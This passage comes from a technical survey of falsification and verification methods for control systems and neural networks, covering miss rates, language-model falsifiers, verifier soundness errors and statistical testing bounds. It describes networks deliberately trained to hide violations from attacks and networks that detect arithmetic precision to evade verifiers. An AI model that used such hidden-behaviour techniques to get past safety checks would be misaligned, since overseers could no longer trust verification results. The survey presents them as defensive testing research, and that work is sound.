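Changing the shape of the inputs can make a tool find a violation every time that it previously always missed. The clearest case is the first-gear requirement on the car. Under the free-input rule, Ψ-TaLiRo used smooth curves for the throttle and brake and found no violation in ten runs. Under the prescribed-input rule, where both pedals stay constant for five seconds and then jump, it found a violation in every run, after ten simulations on average. Random search improved from one success to ten. The sudden jumps probably make it easier to force the car out of first gear.

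ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo also went from no successes with free inputs to ten out of ten with prescribed ones on the magnet's final requirement, NNx.

Prescribed inputs sometimes make the search harder. FReaK needed 2.4 simulations on average to violate the fourth-gear requirement with free inputs. With prescribed inputs it needed 103.0, while random search needed 47.9. For CC4, FReaK's average rose from 176.7 with free inputs to 1,349.9 with prescribed inputs.

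The input shape also affects what counts as a miss. For the steam condenser, no tool reported a violation with prescribed inputs. FReaK found violations under the free-input rule, so the condenser is unsafe for some allowed inputs, but possibly not for any of the prescribed shape. The unsuccessful searches with prescribed inputs may therefore have had no violation to find.

The formulation can matter as much as the input shape. In the bouncing-ball experiment that Zutshi and colleagues published in 2013, splicing quickly found a violation that simulated annealing on complete trajectories had missed, although splicing had the advantage of being given the number of bounces in advance.

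### An unsuccessful search that may not be a miss

The 2025 competition added five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, to make up for a shortage of benchmarks. FalBenchGen generates these models by training neural networks on example inputs and outputs. Tools found violations in all of them except SB2. SB2's requirement is that, at every moment in the first 18 seconds, the output either exceeds 90 or falls below 50 within the next six seconds.

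Every tool's failure to find a violation in SB2 counts as a miss only if a violation is known to exist, and Khandait and colleagues do not give one. They describe the networks as trained on traces that satisfy a particular formula, which leaves open whether SB2 is safe. Even if its designers intended SB2 to contain a violation, a trained network only approximates its examples, so they would have to run it on the planted input to confirm the violation. Until someone does that or finds another violation, SB2 should not count in any tool's miss rate.

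### Language models as falsifiers

The September 2026 study by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tests a search in which a language model proposes each trial, using 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. Before each proposal, the model receives the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent trials. The record of each trial includes the robustness, some of the output values and the moment that determined the robustness. The search was run ten times on each requirement, with up to 100 simulations per run.

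The main model, GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), found violations of 15 requirements in every run and of two others in only some runs, but never found violations of the remaining four. It missed in 54 of 210 runs, or 26%, while FReaK missed none of the same violations. The language model still ranked first or tied for first against the competition tools on 14 of the 21 requirements, because it usually needed fewer simulations when it succeeded.

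It also misses violations of different requirements than random search does. It violated AT1 with its first proposal in every run, but nine times out of ten it failed to violate the magnet's 3% recovery requirement, which random search usually violates well within 100 simulations.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute much of the language model's success to its reasoning about what the signals mean. They tested this with a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, and four versions of the prompt. With the barest version, which contained only numbered inputs, their ranges and the robustness of earlier trials, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine runs out of ten, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the prompt also included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", the model found a violation in all ten runs, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

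More information in the prompt did not always help. On CC5 the model succeeded in all ten runs with the barest prompt, but in only five after the researchers added the formula and the names, and in seven with the fullest prompt. On NNx it found a violation at the first attempt in every run, even when the prompt named no signals and contained no formula. Reasoning about magnets can't explain that result, so the model's ordinary first guess probably happens to violate the requirement.

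Results also varied by model. On CCx, with the fullest prompt, GPT-5-mini succeeded in ten runs, GPT-5-nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. GPT-5-mini also did more reasoning before each proposal than the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra reasoning. Newer and larger models might miss fewer of these violations, but this would have to be measured.

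### Violations planted in neural networks

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) plants violations in neural networks to test whether verifiers give false proofs of safety. Such a test is useful because false proofs can go unnoticed when no tool finds a violation. In the 2023 neural-network verification competition, for example, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for every problem in one benchmark, and no other tool had found a violation there. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

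The problems in SoundnessBench involve single inputs, not trajectories, and have no controller. A network receives a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and assigns it to one of two classes. The class must stay the same when every number changes by at most ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. Searching for a violation is still a non-convex optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to push the score of the correct class below that of the wrong class.

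The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed input, follows the gradient in small steps and moves the input back inside the allowed range whenever it leaves. Because this is a local search, attackers repeat it from many starting points.

To hide a violation from such attacks, Zhou and colleagues chose a random point near a corner of the allowed region and trained the network towards two conflicting goals. The first was to misclassify that point, but only slightly. Once the wrong class's score exceeded the correct class's by 0.01, they stopped training the network to widen the gap, because a larger one would have made the violation easier to find. The second goal was to classify everything else in the region correctly. In each round of training, they ran an attack to find further violations and trained the network to classify those inputs correctly.

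Correcting only the latest input did not work, because each correction tended to undo earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds and trained on them together. In four test settings, networks trained on only the latest input or the last ten contained no hidden violations. Networks trained on the last 300 contained, on average, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten violations the researchers tried to plant.

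After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each planted case again, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and with AutoAttack, a collection of several attack methods. Of 260 planted violations in 26 networks, they kept the 206 that no attack found. These figures don't give a general miss rate for gradient attacks, because the researchers had trained the networks to resist one of the same attacks and then removed every case in which an attack succeeded.

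The hidden violations occupy very small regions. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted points lie on average about 0.00026 from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. The allowed region is a cube with sides of length 1, and a cube extending 0.00026 in every direction from a planted point would fill about 10⁻⁸² of its volume. The unsafe region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling would almost never find a region as small as this cube.

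Verifiers that divide the problem into smaller parts sometimes did better. On two networks with smooth activation functions, α,β-CROWN found four of the eleven hidden violations when it divided up the input region. It found the only one in one network and three of the ten in the other, an average of 65% across the two networks. On most of the other networks, the verifiers found few or none within 100 seconds.

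### Verifiers that declared unsafe networks safe

A verifier that misses a planted violation makes an error only if it then answers "holds", and three verifiers did this. The 2023 competition version of Marabou declared safe 29 of the 30 planted cases in three networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also gave false proofs for networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small blocks of numbers with their averages. In one such network, one of α,β-CROWN's methods declared all nine planted cases safe, and another declared six of them safe.

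The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a software library that both tools use to calculate bounds. Its code relied on neighbouring blocks in an average-pooling layer never overlapping or leaving gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues reported it. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver. A verifier based on a sound method can therefore still be unsound in practice, and agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code.

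The 2025 neural-network verification competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem contains a violation. Under the stricter of two scorings by Kaulen and colleagues, the tools gave 62 wrong answers in the competition's main track. At least 61 of these were on other benchmarks, so the judges penalised at most one answer on SoundnessBench. The verifiers may have made more mistakes there, because the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, and a false proof of safety could go unpenalised if every tool missed the hidden violation. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers in future editions.

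### Why a miss rate does not carry over to a new system

SobolBox, another entrant in the 2025 neural-network competition, searches for violations by spreading sample points evenly over the allowed inputs and improving the most extreme ones by local optimisation. If the results suggest no violation, it answers "holds" without a proof. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound.

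On six benchmarks, other tools settled every problem, so the full number of violations is known:

| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Known violations | Found by SobolBox | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 43 | 9% |
| Image generation | 5 | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 23 | 15 | 35% |
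| Sentence classification | 30 | 647 | 215 | 67% |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 2–100 | 50 | 10 | 80% |

SobolBox missed between none and four fifths of the violations, depending on the problem. The number of inputs does not predict the miss rate, since SobolBox did better on the aircraft parts, with at least 400 inputs, than on the sentences, with only 30. Its miss rate on collision avoidance would have been a poor estimate of its miss rate on sentence classification.

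The sentence benchmark also shows how often "no violation found" can be wrong. SobolBox received credit for answering "holds" on 795 of its 1,080 problems, but α,β-CROWN found that the requirement holds in only 433. At least 362 of those 795 answers (46%) were therefore wrong. Some of these violations may be marginal. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another, so they also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth. With that tolerance, the number of wrong answers from SobolBox in the main track rose from 55 to 437.

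Like SoundnessBench, these are single-input problems, so the percentages do not apply to trajectories. But miss rates vary just as much across the trajectory benchmarks. Random search never missed a violation of CC5 and always missed those of AT1 and CC4. The miss rate depends on how much of the input space is unsafe and whether the robustness leads the search there, and an engineer knows neither for a new system.

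Published rates may also be too favourable because developers tune their tools on problems they know to be unsafe. ATheNA's developers wrote their search formulas after studying the inner workings of each benchmark model. For the competition, Kundu and colleagues used trial and error to look for the smallest amount of training data with which their tool, FlexiFal, still found a violation. In their own study, they also enlarged their neural networks until the falsification rate on a fixed set of problems was satisfactory. An engineer can't tune a tool this way on a new system, because a search that finds nothing may mean either that the settings are poor or that the system is safe.

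## Methods that can show no violation exists, and what they cost

Some methods can show that a system has no violation, but they need information that a simulator alone doesn't provide, such as the system's equations or a limit on how fast its robustness can change. They usually also need far more computation.

### Repeated random starts

The simplest remedy for a local search that gets stuck is to run it again from another random start. Suppose that a random start lands in the basin of attraction of a violation with probability v. Then n independent starts all miss it with probability

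(1 − v)ⁿ.

In the unsafe polynomial system, where v is about 0.55, ten starts all miss the violation about once in 2,700 attempts. If v is 0.0001, 1,500 starts all miss it 86% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 30,000 starts.

If a random start has probability v > 0 of landing in a violation's basin, the probability that n independent starts all miss it approaches zero as n grows. Researchers call a method with this property probabilistically complete. But the engineer doesn't know v, so no finite number of failed starts can rule out a violation. A million starts still miss a basin with v = 10⁻⁸ about 99% of the time. To rule out a violation, the engineer would have to know that every possible violation has a basin above a certain size, and random starts can't establish that.

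Simulated annealing has a similar guarantee. It sometimes accepts a worse input, with a probability that shrinks as a temperature setting falls. Hajek proved in 1988 that, on a finite set of candidates, the search ends at a global minimum with a probability approaching 1 if the temperature at step k is c/log(k) and the constant c is at least as large as the highest climb needed to escape from a local minimum that isn't global. In the unsafe polynomial system, the climb from the local minimum at −0.544 to the hilltop at 0 is 0.128. With c = 0.128, cooling to a temperature of 0.01 takes e^12.8, or about 360,000 steps. Tools with a budget of 1,500 simulations have to cool much faster, so they lose the guarantee. The right c for a new system is also unknown.

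A random tree that finds no violation doesn't prove safety either. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* shows a tree for a point moving in a plane that stops growing just before it reaches the unsafe set, so it would be wrong to take the result as proof of safety. Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, alternate between local optimisation and adding new states to explore from. Their basic algorithm stops only when it finds a violation, so on a safe system it runs forever. They suggest a limit, such as a maximum number of stored states, but reaching that limit doesn't prove that the system is safe.

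### Searching at a sufficient resolution

A search can become a proof if the engineer knows how much the robustness can change between the inputs that the search has tried. The safe polynomial system has the margin

h(w) = w⁴ − 0.5w³ − w² + 0.6

for velocities w between −1 and 1.2. Its slope is never steeper than 3.5, so changing w by d changes the margin by at most 3.5d. A number with this property is a Lipschitz constant. Divide the range into 48 equal cells and compute the margin at the centre of each. No velocity is more than 0.0230 from a centre, so no margin can be more than 0.0803 below the one computed at the nearest centre. All 48 computed margins are at least 0.0806, so the system is safe. In the unsafe system, about 13 of the same 48 velocities would be violations.

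The difficulty is the number of dimensions. Ten inputs with the same spacing give 48¹⁰ cells, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁶. Checking them all at a million simulations per second would take more than 2,000 years.

The Lipschitz constant must also be a true bound. An engineer with only a simulator can record the steepest change seen so far, but the robustness may change faster at untested inputs, and the sampling could then miss a narrow dip between two samples. If the robustness jumps when the gear changes, no Lipschitz constant exists.

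*Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems*, by Cheng and Kumar, extends the argument to whole trajectories. The method searches for trajectories with robustness below a chosen tolerance ε instead of below zero, which is equivalent to enlarging the unsafe set. It samples initial states and inputs densely enough that the robustness of every allowed trajectory differs by less than ε from that of some sampled trajectory. If a violation existed, its robustness would be negative, so some sampled trajectory would have robustness below ε. If the search tries every sample and finds no such trajectory, the system is safe. If it finds only trajectories with robustness between 0 and ε, the result is inconclusive, and the engineer has to try again with a smaller ε.

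The samples are dense enough if

λαₓ + γαᵤ < ε/L,

where αₓ and αᵤ are the radii of the largest gaps between sampled states and between sampled inputs, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the robustness. The factors λ and γ bound how far such gaps can shift a trajectory during the run. If the run has K intervals of s seconds with a constant input in each, and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant Lₓ, then

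λ = (e^(Lₓs(K+1)) − 1) / (e^(Lₓs) − 1),

and γ has a similar form. Both grow exponentially with the length of the run, because a small difference early on can keep growing until the end.

One of Cheng and Kumar's examples is a small aircraft that flies for ten seconds at a speed of about 1 and must end close to a goal. Every two seconds, a disturbance can change its speed by up to 0.01 and its turning rate by up to 0.001. In the original units, λ is about 28,000 and γ about 56,000, and with ε = 0.5 the search would need more than 120,000 combinations of the two disturbances at every step. Cheng and Kumar then measured positions in units ten times as large, which reduced λ to 105 and γ to 191. Six combinations per step were then enough, giving 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of disturbances. None of the trajectories the search constructed entered the enlarged unsafe set, so the aircraft is safe.

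A second example shows the effect of ε. A quantity y starts between 0 and 0.1, obeys dy/dt = 0.2y sin(t²), and must not be between 0.5 and 1.5 at time 9. Its highest possible value at that time is about 0.11, so it is safe by a margin of about 0.39. With ε = 0.5, the enlarged unsafe set included values that y does reach, so the search was inconclusive. With ε = 0.05 and a good choice of units, about 2,000 initial values were enough to prove safety. In the original units, λ and the number of initial values would both be about 10³². Cheng and Kumar call their conditions conservative and write that most practical problems would require very dense sampling.

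*Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* applies the tolerance to the inputs instead. When its algorithms find no counterexample, they guarantee that none exists for inputs up to a fraction l of the permitted strength. The algorithms divide the states into cells so small that if inputs within that limit can reach one point in a cell, full-strength inputs can reach every point in it, so the search needs only one trajectory per cell.

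Suppose the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) starts at 0, has inputs between −1 and 1, and is unsafe in states of 1.9 and above. Its state can get arbitrarily close to 2. With l = 0.9, the weakened inputs keep the state below 1.8, so the guarantee holds even though the system is unsafe at full strength. Any l above 0.95 exposes the violation. Unlike Cheng and Kumar's method, this one covers runs of unlimited length, and its cells don't need to shrink as runs get longer. But it works only for stable systems whose dynamics are linear in each mode.

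### Splitting the problem and bounding each part

Dividing the inputs into equal cells wastes computation where the margin is large. Branch and bound starts with the whole range of inputs and computes a lower bound on the robustness there. If the bound is positive, it discards the range. Otherwise it splits the range in two and repeats this on each half, stopping if it finds a violation. With the same Lipschitz constant, branch and bound proves the safe polynomial system safe with 20 cells instead of 48 equal ones. It computes 39 margins in total, including those for cells that it later splits. The cells around w = 0.92, where the margin is lowest, are one eighth as wide as the largest ones.

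For neural networks, verifiers calculate the bounds from the network's weights. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the robustness is

0.2 + ReLU(x) − x.

Suppose the robustness is ReLU(x) − x + 0.2, where x is at most 1. Its true minimum is 0.2, so no violation exists. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Since ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, it gives a lower bound of −0.8, which doesn't rule out a violation. Splitting on the sign of x does rule one out. When x is negative, the unit outputs 0 and the robustness is 0.2 − x, which is above 0.2. Otherwise, the unit outputs x and the robustness is exactly 0.2.

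A network with N such units has at most 2ᴺ combinations of signs and is linear within each. A verifier that splits on signs and solves each linear case exactly must therefore finish eventually, so the method is complete. The collision-avoidance networks in the neural-network competition have 300 units each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the bounds eliminate nearly all combinations early. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that doing some or all of this work on a graphics processor makes it much faster.

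An engineer can also hand the choice of signs to a general-purpose solver. For a unit with input x between −1 and 1 and output y, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ b, y ≤ x + 1 − b, with b equal to 0 or 1,

describe the ReLU exactly. If b is 0, they force y to be 0, and if b is 1, they force y to equal x. Everything except the choice of b is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear programme. If the solver proves that no solution violates the requirement, the system is safe. FReaK solves such programmes for a learned model, so a proof that the model has no violation would not extend to the actual system.

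Requirements over time also need such variables. According to *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets*, the standard encoding adds one for each part of the formula at each time step, and the worst-case solving time is exponential in their number. A formula with five parts, checked at the 181 samples of the magnet's recovery requirements, would need 905 variables. Using fewer time steps shortens the worst-case solving time but may miss a violation that occurs between two of them.

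Sato, An and colleagues (2024) avoid fixed time steps in *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications (Extended Version)*. Their solver also chooses when parts of the formula switch between true and false, and the engineer limits the number of these moments. If the solver reports that no violation exists, the result holds for every trajectory within that limit.

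The method of Sato and colleagues needs a system that linear constraints with integer variables can describe, at least approximately. They point out that carmakers rarely have such a model of a real vehicle, because many components come from suppliers as black boxes. They therefore use very simple models, such as two cars in one lane with freely chosen accelerations. If a simple model allows everything a real car can do, a proof that the model has no violation also holds for the car, but a violation found in the model may be impossible for the car.

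### Relaxing the problem until it is convex

If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on the ReLU become convex and reduce to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

This is a convex relaxation. It allows every pair of x and y that the original constraints allow, and some others. Its minimum robustness can therefore be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so the system is safe if the relaxation's minimum is positive. In the example, y ≥ x gives 0.2 + y − x ≥ 0.2, which proves safety without any splitting. Interval arithmetic failed on the same problem because it ignored the connection between x and y.

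A different relaxation works for polynomials. It looks for a way to write the margin as a sum of squares plus a positive constant. For the safe polynomial system, one solution is

h(w) = (w² − w/4 − 5/8)² + (3/16)(w − 5/6)² + 19/240.

Squares are never negative, so the margin is at least 19/240, or about 0.079, for every w. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets. Finding such a formula is a convex problem, but it grows quickly with the number of variables, and some positive polynomials in several variables have no such formula.

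When a relaxation gives a negative minimum, the point where it occurs may not correspond to any real trajectory. A verifier can simulate the nearest real input, which sometimes reveals a violation, or split the problem and relax each part again. Most of the leading neural-network verifiers combine relaxation and splitting.

### Enclosing every reachable state

Another family of verifiers computes a set that contains every state the system could be in at each time step. If none of these sets intersects the unsafe set, the system is safe.

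The sets can grow much larger than necessary. For example, a verifier might always use an upright square to enclose the possible positions of the point that circles the origin. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square around it is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, the possible positions are back where they began, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. A verifier can avoid it for linear systems by using shapes that turn with the system, but nonlinear dynamics enlarge the sets in other ways.

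If an enlarged set touches the unsafe set, the verifier can't determine whether a real trajectory reaches it. The verifier can compute tighter sets and try again, but in general this process isn't guaranteed to end.

These methods need different information and leave the question open in different ways:

| Method | What the engineer must supply | Result that leaves safety undecided |
|---|---|---|
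| Resolution-complete search (Cheng and Kumar) | Limits on how fast the dynamics and the robustness can change | A sampled trajectory with robustness between 0 and ε |
| Branch and bound | A way to compute valid lower bounds | Time runs out before every part has a positive bound |
| Mixed-integer encoding | Equations that linear constraints and whole-number choices can describe | Time runs out, or the solution exists only in an approximate model |
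| Convex relaxation | Equations with a known convex outer approximation | A negative minimum at a point that no real trajectory reaches |
| Reachable sets | Equations and the set of initial states | An enclosing set that touches the unsafe set |

### A proof that depends on the falsifier

Most of these methods cover a limited stretch of time. A Lyapunov function can cover unlimited time, and it replaces the search over trajectories with a search over single states. It is an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the point where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If these conditions hold throughout a region that contains the whole set of states with V ≤ β, a trajectory that starts in that set never leaves it. The trajectory is then safe forever if the set contains no unsafe states.

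Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a neural network to be such a function and learn a controller at the same time. After each round of training, a falsifier looks for a state x that satisfies

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0).

When the falsifier finds a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions, Chang and colleagues add it to the training data and train again. They stop when the falsifier finds no such state, and conclude that the controller is stable.

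This conclusion would be unreliable if the falsifier could miss violations. Training would make the problem worse than in an ordinary test, because it removes the violations the falsifier can find, and those that remain would tend to be the ones it misses.

Chang and colleagues therefore use dReal, a delta-complete solver. It reports either that the constraint has no solution or that a slightly weaker constraint has one, where δ sets how much weaker. The first answer is always correct. For the safe polynomial system, a violation is a solution of h(w) ≤ 0. With δ = 0.01, the weaker constraint is, in effect, h(w) ≤ 0.01. The margin never falls below 0.08, so the weaker constraint has no solution either, and the solver must report that there is none. With δ = 0.1, velocities near 0.92 satisfy the weaker constraint, so the solver may give either answer.

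The weakening makes the problem solvable in principle. Gao, Avigad and Clarke showed in 2012 that delta-complete algorithms exist for a wide class of constraints over bounded regions, including ones with sines and exponentials, for which no algorithm can always decide the exact problem. The weakened problem is still NP-hard.

Unlike most falsifiers, this one never misses a violation, but it may report false ones because the solver can return a state that satisfies only the weaker constraint. Such a report would be a false alarm in testing, but here it just adds another example to the training data.

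The method produced certificates for four small systems. Checking took about 760 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for a pendulum with two, although the robot also needed more rounds of training. The robot's proof also covers a smaller region, holding only up to a distance of 0.5 from the target state, compared with 6 for the pendulum.

These proofs don't cover states in a small ball around the target, which the falsification constraint leaves out because numerical errors would cause trouble there. For two of the systems, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly at the end because dReal would otherwise have run into numerical problems, so those proofs cover only the relaxed conditions.

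### Combining search and proof

Many verifiers run a falsifier first, since finding a violation quickly saves a proof attempt. The tool NNV, for example, starts with a fixed number of simulations. If it finds no violation, it computes a rough enclosure of the network's possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set if time allows.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for how much each part contributes. The main track had 3,373 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs a gradient search for violations and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the full range of techniques.

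| Tool | Violations found | Proofs of safety | Total decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So on these problems, a simple search finds most of the known violations, and the more elaborate techniques are needed mainly to prove safety.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. The 2026 competition included these problems, though the tools did not solve all of them:

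| Problem | Inputs | Network parameters | What a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded state space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Part of the input space |
| Recognising objects in a room | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres |
| Classifying photographs | 150,000 | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels of one image |

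The safety-certificate benchmark is closest to controller falsification. Each of its networks already contains the controller, the dynamics and the safety constraints. The verifier must show that the certified set contains no unsafe states and that the system can't leave it. Verifiers had settled all of these problems by 2025, but none of the systems has more than six state variables.

Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When researchers first published the collision-avoidance problems, each took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem, and by 2025 the tools had together settled all 186. Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of α,β-CROWN also cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half that year with a new way of eliminating parts of the problem.

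Verification still fails on many problems with larger networks. For one 2026 benchmark, researchers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained specifically to make proofs easier, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%), with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%.

The highest rate came from the wider of two otherwise similar networks. The wider network classified 85.4% of images correctly, against 83.5% for the narrower one, but α,β-CROWN proved its answers robust for only 60.3% of images, against 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network, against 6.6% for the narrower one. The difference in timeouts is larger than the difference in proofs, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

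A verifier's results can also help a falsifier. An outer bound on the reachable states helped Bogomolov and colleagues' optimiser find violations that it otherwise missed. Branch and bound helps in a similar way, because the falsifier no longer needs to search the regions already discarded.

### Errors in code and arithmetic

SoundnessBench showed that a verifier can give false proofs even when its method is sound in theory. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of them, and its developer traced many of its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58 although its core method is complete, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

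These counts include false alarms as well as false proofs, and they leave out any false proof that no other tool refuted. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems decided and no recorded errors. That record is good evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but it doesn't rule out unrefuted false proofs.

Rounding errors complicate the definition of a correct answer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a problem safe while another returned a counterexample to it, and both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

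Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store. A network can use the result of such a sum to switch on hidden behaviour.

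Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of arithmetic operations and change their outputs in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong guarantees for some of the deployed networks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the network it analysed would still differ from the deployed one. These networks were designed as attacks, and an ordinary network's outputs are much less likely to change so much. But where a proof leaves only a tiny margin, rounding alone could turn a safe output into an unsafe one. A falsifier that runs the deployed program avoids this problem for the violations it reports, because it observes the program's actual outputs.

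Verifiers can instead analyse the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that assumed the function never decreases could therefore reach a false conclusion about the program. However, the software verifiers capable of this analysis do not scale well to large networks.

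Testing can catch some errors in verifiers. ACT, another entrant in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs fall within the bounds it has computed. Any output outside those bounds reveals a bug. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "holds" verdict. If a verifier has split a problem into thousands of parts, the proof might need something like a Farkas certificate for each part. It could be very long, but a small independent program could check it without relying on the verifier. The proof would still apply only to the network in exact arithmetic unless that program also accounted for rounding.

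## What an unsuccessful search supports in a safety claim

After a search that finds no violation, an engineer can make claims of very different strength. They are, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This search found no violation | A record of the inputs it tried and how it ended |
| At most a stated share of inputs violate the requirement | Independent random tests from a fixed distribution, none of which produced a violation |
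| This model has no violation for these inputs and this horizon | A proof, from a verifier or from a complete search that ran to its end |
| The real system is safe | A proof or very strong statistics, and evidence that the model, inputs, horizon and requirement all match real use |

The weakest claim is nearly always true but uninformative. Khandait (2022) writes in *Inside the Box* that often nothing can be said about a black-box system when the search finds no violating input. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) write in *Part-X* that falsification offers no guarantees after a finite number of tests, and that this major limitation keeps it out of certification procedures.

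The ranking assumes that every claim is about the same system. A thousand random tests of a real car may provide more evidence about that car than a proof about a poor simulation of it.

### The bound from independent tests

Suppose that a share p of the inputs in some distribution violate the requirement. As with repeated random starts, n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

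p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true share of violations exceeded this bound, a series of n tests would produce no violations less than 5% of the time. An engineer whose n tests produce no violations can therefore state with 95% confidence that the share is at most the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n for large n.

| Independent tests, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violating share |
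|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 250,000 | 0.0012% |

The 95% describes how often the method gives a true bound. It isn't the probability that this system is below the bound, which would also depend on how likely violations seemed before the test. The engineer must count every test, including any set aside as unrealistic.

A violation can exist even when the bound on its probability is very low. Pedrielli and colleagues tested a simulated F-16 whose control system should keep it from hitting the ground. The tester chooses the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. From a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, at least 250,000 uniformly random simulations produced no crash, which gives a bound of 0.0012% on the probability of a crash. But their search method found a crash from the same altitude in 4 of its 50 runs, so the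 aircraft was unsafe even though the bound was probably correct.

By the same arithmetic, showing that at most one input in a million causes a violation takes about three million tests without a violation, or five weeks at one simulation per second. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for road tests in 2016. They found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers.

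### A share of the search space is not a failure rate

The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Testers usually draw each throttle or brake setting uniformly from its range, which no driver does. Random settings almost never keep the throttle open long enough for the simulated car to exceed 120, but a driver joining a motorway might keep it open that long.

The share also depends on how the engineer describes the inputs. One competition requirement is that the car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the results of Khandait and colleagues, random search found a violation after an average of 4.1 simulations with free inputs and 74.1 with prescribed ones, so the violating share was about 24% with free inputs and 1.3% with prescribed ones.

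To estimate a failure rate in actual use, the engineer has to draw inputs from a distribution that matches that use, perhaps from recorded drives. Even then, a failure rate of 0.2% per run would allow 2,000 violations in a million runs.

### Why the bound fails for an optimiser

An optimiser chooses each test based on earlier ones, so its tests are not independent. In the unsafe polynomial system, a small-step search starting from −1 never finds a violation, although 28% of the allowed velocities are violations. After 1,500 steps, the formula would give a bound of 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of 140.

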